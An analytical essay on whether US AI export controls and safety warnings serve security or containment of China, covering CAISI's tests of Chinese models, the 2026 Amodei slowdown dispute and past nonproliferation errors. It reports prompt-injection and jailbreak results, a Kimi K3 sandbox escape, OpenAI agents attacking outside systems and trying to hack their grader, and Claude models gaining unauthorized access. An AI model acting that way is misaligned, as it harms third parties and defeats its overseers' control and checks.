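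The treatment of a friendly government supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a license, under a bilateral agreement on AI. The United States had earlier restricted sales to the Emirates for fear of leaks to China, so the change could be consistent with a military aim if the Emirates have become a more reliable partner. But someone worried mainly about losing control of AI would want to know how the buyers would test their models, and their status as an American partner does not show that.

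### The American tests of Chinese models

The US government also tests Chinese AI models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American AI safety institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Anyone who suspects that safety is a cover for commerce will notice that the same department issues the export controls and promotes American business.

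CAISI's first large comparison came out in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. It reported these results:

- The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. In a simulation they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
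- When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The jailbreaking test is relevant to catastrophic risk, since a model that is so easily jailbroken will help more people who want to do harm. The narrative test concerns propaganda, which is a product fault but not a catastrophe. CAISI ran it because the AI Action Plan directed it to check Chinese models for the Party's talking points. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of those talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English, so the fault would matter less to a user in Nairobi than the general finding suggests.

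Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 results as a victory, saying they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI, however, called the results preliminary, said its measurements had known limitations, and said that including a model did not imply it was better than any other, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Lutnick's comments are more likely if the aim was commercial, while CAISI's caveats are what one would expect from people trying to measure the models.

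In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes open models, accused the government of turning open science into a "security scare". He pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of hidden malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. He was right, and a reader who had heard only Lutnick might have assumed otherwise. Senator Young's office (2025) had published a letter the month before asking Lutnick's department to look for backdoors in Chinese open-source models. But Hartford's point does not undermine the finding about jailbreaks, which does not depend on a backdoor.

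CAISI's 2026 methods are a better guide to whether its numbers can be trusted. To evaluate DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined results from many benchmarks using a technique from school examinations. The technique assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for solving hard tasks than easy ones.

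By this measure DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. Much of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some private ones that a company cannot prepare for. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not simply pick those that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly.

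CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 evaluation had found a comparable American model cheaper. An agency that wanted only to sell American AI would have had good reason to leave this out.

The results for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were mixed. Publicly available attacks never hijacked it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did. CAISI measured how detailed those answers were, not whether they were accurate, so the biology test can show that a safeguard is weak but not that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

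In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the main exercise, a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the testers noted that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

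Britain is an American ally, but it has less to gain than Washington from embarrassing Moonshot. The result also makes it harder to present Chinese AI as the main danger. In CAISI's evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 and GLM-5.2 scored 21 on a test of building software attacks. CAISI had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do. It found the most dangerous abilities in American models. The chief problem with the Chinese models was their weaker safeguards, which anyone who downloads the models can remove.

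Some critics in Congress think CAISI has been too gentle. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained in a letter that it had stopped publishing results on propaganda in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). If Washington ran these tests mainly to discredit Chinese products, it gave up results that would have helped. Khanna also cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet, and asked how the Commerce Department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. Asking about every company's models, including American ones, would have addressed that danger better.

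In the same letter, Khanna noted that one CAISI director had lost the job after four days and another had resigned after three months, and cited public reporting that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its assessments. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) had released a letter citing a newspaper report that the White House was reining in CAISI. A government whose first concern was catastrophic risk would probably have given its main testing body more stability and freedom to publish. CAISI's treatment is one of the better reasons to doubt that safety comes first in Washington, though it is no reason to doubt the tests that CAISI completed.

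American agencies have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. When American officials said Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to Georgetown University's introduction to the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The two claims are consistent only if Chinese companies distill models other than American ones. In September the US National Security Agency and two other agencies repeated the accusation and advised American companies on defenses, and the ministry responded again in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). A commercial aim would be enough to explain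 the accusation, since American developers lose their advantage when others distill their models. The accusation could also serve security, if the copy has the original's abilities without its safeguards.

### Military security and catastrophic AI risk

Military security and catastrophic AI risk are separate concerns, so US policymakers can sincerely intend the controls to protect military security even if the controls do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

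Chip controls could reduce catastrophic risk by delaying Chinese models. Many of the best ones are open-weight, so nobody can recall them after release. If a chip shortage delays such a model by several months, banks and hospitals have longer to repair the flaws it could exploit. The eight-month gap that CAISI measured would be valuable for this purpose, but CAISI did not show that the controls caused it.

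But the export controls do not restrict most of the world's computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. If the danger comes from training ever more capable models, most of it arises in the United States, where the controls do not limit computing power. To reduce that danger, the US government would need rules for American developers, such as tests they must pass before releasing a model.

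The controls may also have side effects that make AI less safe. Jin and colleagues studied how often programmers copied public software projects for large language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, copying rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest when the US restricted chips. This is an association, and many other things were happening in Chinese AI at the time. But if the controls pushed Chinese developers toward open models, they encouraged open release, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

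Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries that when a government restricts technology without offering a supervised alternative, some users turn to smugglers or unmonitored services. He concludes that restrictions can hide a risk without reducing it much. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes's argument is weaker against the military case for controls, because an army that has to smuggle its chips will usually get fewer of them and pay more.

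Some of Washington's actions make little sense unless it takes the shared danger seriously. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. A government that had made up the danger to hold China back would gain little from sharing ways to test for it. Bessent also said that the two countries would keep competing, and within ten days the bureau published its rule on rented computing, which his department had helped to write.

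The dialogue requires very little of the United States, however, while a mandatory limit on American developers could shrink its lead. The evidence so far suggests that Washington takes catastrophic risk seriously enough to discuss it with Beijing, but gives higher priority to staying ahead.

### Why a mixed motive does not make a warning false

Suppose a ferry company warns the public that its competitor's boat has a rotten hull. The company wants the competitor's passengers, but the hull may still be rotten, and an inspector can check. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

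Motive does affect how much a listener should learn from the warning alone. Suppose an Indonesian minister thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain Chinese model could give real help to someone making a pathogen. Washington then announces that the model could. If she believes Washington would say so whether or not it was true, she has learned nothing, and her estimate should stay at 30 percent rather than fall to 5. People who call such warnings a pretext often make the mistake of treating a self-interested warning as evidence that there is no danger.

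Suppose a Chinese laboratory says the same thing, and the minister thinks it would be four times as likely to say so if the danger were real than if it were not. Her odds rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, or about 63 percent. The Chinese scientists and the critics of American policy matter so much to the defenders' case because they have less reason to exaggerate, so their warnings are evidence of danger in a way that Lutnick's are not.

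Because DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, the minister's own engineers could also download the models and repeat many of CAISI's tests. They could not repeat PortBench or the biology questions, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. For those, she would have to trust CAISI or ask another country to write its own tests.

Everyone else in the dispute also has a stake in the position they take, which does not by itself make them wrong. Nvidia earns money from the sales to China that it calls safe, Hartford makes open models and defends them, and Beijing gains support abroad by calling the controls containment.

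A government's motive is more useful for predicting what it will do next. If Washington mainly wants to stay ahead, other countries can expect it to relax controls when a sale is profitable, tighten them when a rival catches up, and hesitate to restrain its own companies, whether or not the danger is real. The minister could therefore accept CAISI's findings about Kimi K3 and still not want Washington to decide who may use it.

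## The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and asking Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. Chinese media had responded calmly to his January essay on the dangers of AI, but the day after the new one appeared, Global Times called it a plan to contain China.

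Many people inside the companies already wanted a slowdown. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the industry a few days before Amodei's essay, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

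### The argument for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for acting now because, since about the summer, AI has increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He fears that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

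Amodei does not want to stop training models. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so there is something to study, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever other companies did.
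2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways of verifying that everyone complies.

### The argument about China

Amodei warned that America and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also wrote that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He also wanted action against distillation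 and better protection of model weights from theft. He predicted that together these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

The American lead connects the two arguments. Amodei thinks China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States slowed down expecting China to do the same, and China did not. He therefore wants any agreement to be strictly verified, and in the near term he wants democracies to slow down only as much as they can while staying ahead. The Chinese news site Guancha described this reasoning accurately in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), although it complained in the headline that Americans drag China into the debate whether or not they want to slow AI down.

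CAISI measured an American lead of about eight months over DeepSeek's V4. With that lead, American developers could not spend a year or two on safety work and still be first. They would need either a longer lead, which the restrictions are supposed to provide, or a simultaneous slowdown in China, and Amodei asks for both.

But Amodei supported chip controls before he called for a slowdown, which gave him a new reason for them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. By January 2026 Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to The Irish Times (2026). In an essay that June, he listed export controls among the policies safety advocates had used to try to "preserve optionality", or keep choices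 open for later.

### The distillation accusation

Relations between Anthropic and Beijing were already bad that week. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models, including Anthropic's Claude. ABC News reported that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, repeated that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". On September 11 the foreign ministry called an Anthropic report about alleged China-linked activities a smear.

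A Chinese reader could therefore see the American government and Anthropic, an American company, make the same accusation within days of each other, and then see Anthropic's chief executive ask for a crackdown. This looks like coordination, although Anthropic had its own reason to complain if the accusation was true, because Claude was one of the models Chinese developers had allegedly copied.

The accusation also affects how risky a slowdown would be for the United States. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, slower progress in America would slow them too. If they rely mostly on their own research, as Beijing says, they could catch up while American developers slowed down. Amodei's plan is therefore safest for the United States if the agencies are right about distillation, but he also wants to stop distillation.

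### Replies from Beijing and the Chinese press

Two days before the essay appeared, the Global Times reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. The report, as translated by Cowhig, nowhere suggests that the warning served to hold China back.

The tone changed on September 13, when a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" directed at China and the slowdown a "silent AI Cold War", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The Chinese text, reprinted in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), describes Amodei's plan as choking off China's supplies first and negotiating a joint slowdown afterwards. This summary is hostile but fairly accurate. The editorial is less accurate when it says he wants to exclude China from global AI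 governance, since the third step of his plan is an agreement that would include China.

The same editorial acknowledges that rapid progress in AI has brought real safety risks, including loss of control, and that these are a problem for all humanity. Global Times was therefore accusing Amodei of using a danger it accepted as real. The Decoder, a Western technology site, had already made the Cold War comparison about an earlier Amodei essay, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

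The foreign ministry's response was milder. On September 14 its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not say whether he meant fear of AI or fear of China, but fear of China is likelier because a reporter had asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that Washington was pursuing technological hegemony. However, the only commerce ministry statement mentioned in the Associated Press story on ABC News is about distillation, so it is less certain that the ministry commented on the essay.

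Global Times also interviewed three specialists. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's argument "biased and contradictory" because Amodei admits that a global slowdown needs China but then asks for measures to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who had urged Washington in an earlier article to work with China on AI safety, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who researches robotics in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe AI will decide national security, he argued, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. But Liu also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

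The former Global Times editor Hu Xijin was more generous about Amodei's motives. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to make the AI frontier slowdown a cage for Chinese AI development"), Hu (2026) believes that Amodei really does want to remove a danger. Hu describes the risks of AI agents as serious and mentions people who install them on a separate computer to protect their bank passwords. But he thinks Amodei also wants to hold back competition from Chinese models, which Hu puts only three to six months behind.

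She Zongming made a similar distinction in the DoNews article *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, using a popular martial arts novel. In the novel, fighters kill one another over a manual of secret techniques until the master Wang Chongyang wins it in a contest, seals it away and forbids his students to use it. She Zongming compares advanced AI to the manual and thinks people have good reason to fear it, but argues that the other fighters trusted Wang because he did not sell manuals, whereas Anthropic sells AI.

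On September 18, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) set out the commercial case in more detail. It pointed out that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, seeking $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The company had also signed huge contracts for computing power, including one with Amazon worth more than $100 billion over ten years, and had not slowed its own work. Zhang Xiaorong, an analyst in Beijing, suggested that Anthropic could present any weakening in its revenue growth as responsible behavior. Several Americans were just as suspicious. David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump White House, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to keep competitors out.

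### A DeepSeek researcher's post

The angriest reply came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, in a personal blog post published on September 13 that spread widely in China. Irene Zhang (2026) translates and discusses the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

Liu Shengyu writes kernels, the specialized code that runs a model's calculations on chips, and expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. He keeps going because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He thinks AI could make everyone better off, which he calls communism, or lead to a future he names after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent that future, and writes that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI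 would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

Irene Zhang rightly calls the comparison grotesque. It also has the same structure as Amodei's argument about China. In both, a technology is about to become enormously powerful, and the wrong people must not get it first. Liu Shengyu makes the exclusion charge because he expects AI to surpass human experts soon.

Comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive. Some people called Amodei's warnings tired alarmism, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked for its removal. Commenters on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, but prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, also covered the post sympathetically.

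Irene Zhang explains political analysts' distrust differently from engineers'. Analysts in Beijing read American blogs and papers closely, but look to balance sheets and polls to explain what Americans do. She says a conspiratorial way of thinking that dates from the Mao era leads them to expect a coordinated plot against China, so they often miss how sincere Americans are in their beliefs and how bitterly they disagree. Over the summer she told a Chinese man who works around AI that Amodei thinks AI brings national power, that democracies should therefore lead in it, and that the United States should therefore restrict chips. The man was baffled that Amodei had no further reasons.

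Chinese engineers, by contrast, grew up with international research and assumed that they and their American colleagues wanted much the same things. They are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. On this account, the engineers are angry because they are disappointed, and more because of what Amodei said about China than what he said about AI. The two Global Times pieces fit this account. On September 10 the paper relayed a warning from Anthropic staff that made no demands on China, and it attacked Amodei only when his warning came with demands for chip controls. But one piece was a news report and the other an editorial, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

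### Whether asking for both shows bad faith

Xiang is right that Amodei asks for cooperation and restriction at once, but people often want to cooperate with a rival and restrict it too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles while Washington kept restricting technology sales to Moscow. Someone who feared both runaway AI and Chinese power would probably write an essay much like Amodei's.

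The critics could mean that Amodei does not believe his own warning, or that he does not want an agreement. His demands on China are poor evidence for the first claim. A pretext is useful to someone who cannot state their real aim, but Amodei had already argued publicly for chip controls without calling for a slowdown. Shultz (2026) reports with some scorn, in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

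The slowdown itself also divided people who wanted America to stay ahead. President Trump rejected it on September 13, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that the plan would help China, the opposite of Beijing's accusation. If Amodei's only aim were to hold China back, he could have asked for the restrictions alone, which would have been simpler and won him more support in Washington.

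The suspicion of a commercial motive is harder to dismiss. Anthropic gains if investors think its product could change history, and Liu Shaoshan is right that a warning can serve as an advertisement. Anthropic's long contracts for computing power are weak evidence of such a motive, because Amodei never proposed to stop building models. It matters more that Anthropic had not slowed down on its own. Amodei wants companies to slow down together so that none loses its commercial advantage. The plan is coherent, but a company unwilling to lose money for its principles would propose the same thing.

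The evidence of danger does not depend on Amodei's word, though. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, and Anthropic disclosed on September 9 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in four incidents. Chen Qingrui (2026), in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported those four incidents as a sign that AI systems were exceeding the boundaries their developers had set.

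Those incidents still raise a difficulty for Amodei, because they happened at American companies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. If nobody can control such a system, it matters less who builds it first. Amodei could answer that a careful leader is safer than a careless one, but that is a reason to keep careful developers in front, and his own examples are not evidence that American developers are careful.

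The double-standard charge is still weaker against Amodei than against Washington, because the first two steps of his plan would bind American companies before any agreement bound Chinese ones. But to protect the American companies' lead, he would limit how much they slow down, and he proposes no comparable protection for China.

The critics have a better case about the offer to cooperate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power, according to ABC News. A freelance policy adviser argued in a Straits Times letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after labeling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

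*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of restrictions to get both sides to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, offers China less. It again asks for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would agree to slow down and still not get the chips. China would gain protection from a danger that threatens Chinese people too, which is worth a great deal if Amodei is right about the danger. But Chinese leaders would find the offer attractive only if they accepted his estimate of the danger, and his other demands make them less likely to believe him.

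### What could count against the charge

Experts in the Global Times also saw containment in the American refusal to slow down. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecom industry observer Ma Jihua says that officials who reject a moratorium want to preserve American hegemony, while companies that want a slowdown are trying to stop competitors from catching up. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming advantage.

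If slowing AI development and refusing to slow it both count as signs that Americans want to contain China, then neither choice is evidence that they do. Someone who already believed this on September 11 gained no further reason to believe it from the side Amodei took in his essay or the side Trump took in his reply. The charge might still be true, but it would need other support.

Ma and Li may be making a more modest claim, that Americans on both sides want to stay ahead of China but disagree about how. Trump and Amodei have both said so, and this claim is well supported. But it does not show that the fear of runaway AI is an excuse, because people who share that goal can still disagree honestly about whether AI development needs to slow down.

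Ma also predicted, "No company will actually slow down." Ma would be wrong about any American developer that held back a finished model for several months while a Chinese rival caught up, and lost customers as a result. Outside evaluators could confirm that the delay was real. Amodei wrote in November that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, though readers in Beijing would have more reason to trust them if some came from outside the United States.

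Other events would weaken the containment reading. The principles Amodei proposed for American law in November include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed such limits and kept them when Chinese models caught up, it would be hard to argue that safety had only been an excuse for staying ahead. An offer to relax the chip controls in return for a slowdown that both sides could verify would be even stronger evidence, because it would give up the main tool of containment. But if American companies lobbied for the restrictions on China and against the limits on themselves, the suspicion would deserve more weight than Amodei's essay gives it.

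The same test applies to American distrust of China. Americans can say Beijing is racing if it refuses to slow down and planning to cheat if it agrees. Amodei asks for verification because of the fear of cheating, and inspections covering both countries would also let Chinese critics check whether American companies had kept their word.

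## Nonproliferation disputes that left a record of distrust

In 1993, inspectors settled a nonproliferation dispute between the United States and China, but the two governments did not trust each other any more than before. Nonproliferation means efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the means to make or deliver them. The United States has led many of these efforts since 1945. Critics in China, India and other countries complain that some US accusations were false and that many of the rules are unequal.

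### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993 the container ship Yinhe left China for the Persian Gulf. American intelligence agencies believed it was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, ingredients of mustard gas and nerve gas, to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalls in an oral history that his colleagues considered the intelligence "solid gold" (excerpted in van Heijst 2018, *Spy vs Spy*). The intelligence reached the White House in the president's daily briefing, and the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, insisted on stopping the cargo.

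American diplomats first asked whether Chinese law allowed anyone to sell the chemical abroad. China's foreign ministry replied that selling it to Iran would be illegal. The Americans then named the ship and asked China to turn it around. Chinese officials said they had checked and that the chemicals were not aboard.

American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe to the Gulf. China made the dispute public on August 8, saying it had proposed a third-party inspection four days earlier and that the United States had at first refused, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Yinhe Incident* (2008). China also said the ship had to drift for more than 20 days while its crew ran short of fresh water.

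The search finally took place in the Saudi port of Dammam. Tkacik says that about 23 people from the CIA and a large Chinese delegation attended. The Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods. The inspectors then opened every other container on the ship, several hundred in all. American, Chinese and Saudi government representatives signed a certificate stating that the chemicals were not on board.

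State Department spokesman Mike McCurry called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and thanked China for cooperating but did not apologize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. An unnamed senior official told the newspaper he did not care whether the chemicals had been on the ship. He said the important thing was "that people notice we're going to act".

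That remark is more damaging than the error. Every intelligence agency is sometimes wrong, and McCurry could reasonably say that the United States had acted on what looked like credible evidence. But if officials think a false accusation was useful because it showed they were tough, the country they accused has little reason to help them next time.

Beijing demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. *China Rebukes U.S. Error* (1993), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, reported that it accused the United States of "hegemonism and power politics". The official magazine Outlook wrote that the U.S. accusation was not an isolated incident and reflected the fixed ideas of "some Americans", according to the South China Morning Post's *Washington told to learn from Yinhe*.

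China also used the mistake to cast doubt on the accusation that it had sold M-11 missile parts to Pakistan, over which Washington had just imposed sanctions. The Los Angeles Times observed that Chinese officials described both accusations in the same language, to suggest that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles too. Tkacik said in 2001 that China had continued to cite the Yinhe when it rejected American intelligence.

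Chinese state media have since added that the United States cut off the ship's GPS signal, and cite this as a reason China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. The Los Angeles Times' reports from September 1993 do not mention GPS, so this claim is less certain than the rest of the story.

Nobody has fully explained the error. Some American officials believed that the crew had unloaded the chemicals or dumped them at sea. Others suspected that China had planted false information to embarrass Washington, but Tkacik says they could never establish whether it was a trap or bad luck. Di Hua, a Chinese researcher at Stanford, said in 1994 that the chemicals had been on the original cargo list and that Chinese customs had restricted them. If so, the Americans had accurate but outdated information. Unlike Di Hua's account, the dumping and trap theories let American officials go on believing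 the worst of China after an inspection had cleared it.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Ten years later, the United States made a much graver accusation and went to war over it. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the U.N. Security Council with what he called "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence" (Powell, 2003). He said that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for making biological agents, mounted on perhaps 18 trucks. He also said that, by a conservative estimate, it had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons agent.

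Powell also said that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes from 11 countries. He said most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb. He acknowledged that other experts, and the Iraqis, said the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

Iraq had given the world good reason to be suspicious. It had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own people. Inspectors searched its main nuclear sites in 1991 and found no weapons program. Only a defector's information exposed the large program Iraq was hiding. Iraq then took four years to admit it had made biological weapons.

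The inspectors who had returned to Iraq in November 2002 reported to the Security Council on March 7, 2003. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had sent teams to about 350 sites. They had found no evidence of the mobile factories and no underground stores, according to the United Nations meeting record (2003). But Blix said Iraq should have been able to produce more documents about its old weapons, and it was only then destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. He expected the remaining checks to take months.

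Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was more definite. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he said inspectors had visited 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear program. Iraq's design documents and purchase records showed that the tubes were probably for copying a rocket. He also said documents describing a uranium sale from Niger to Iraq were "not authentic".

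China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, asked the Security Council to let the inspectors continue. Iraq's representative accused the Americans and British of trying to "trump up" evidence. The inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program when they left on March 17, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. The invasion began three days later.

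The United States then sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The team found a few old chemical munitions but no stockpile. Powell had shown satellite photographs of a depot where, he said, a source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons. The team investigated the depot extensively and found that no such activity had taken place there.

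The investigators also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons once the UN lifted its sanctions. They relied partly on prisoners who feared prosecution and so had reason to mislead them, but several senior Iraqis said the same. Fears about Iraq's intentions were therefore better founded than claims about its stockpiles, though an intention to make weapons someday would have been a much weaker argument for invading in March 2003.

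The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission that examined how American intelligence had gone wrong, says of the main prewar judgments, "These assessments were all wrong." Nearly everything the agencies believed about the mobile factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before Powell spoke, but nobody told Powell. The speech also included claims from another source whom officials had already identified as a fabricator.

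The aluminum tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts' theory was almost impossible to disprove, because they took both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it. The agencies were partly overcorrecting for their November 1990 estimate that Iraq would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they were shocked to learn how much closer it was.

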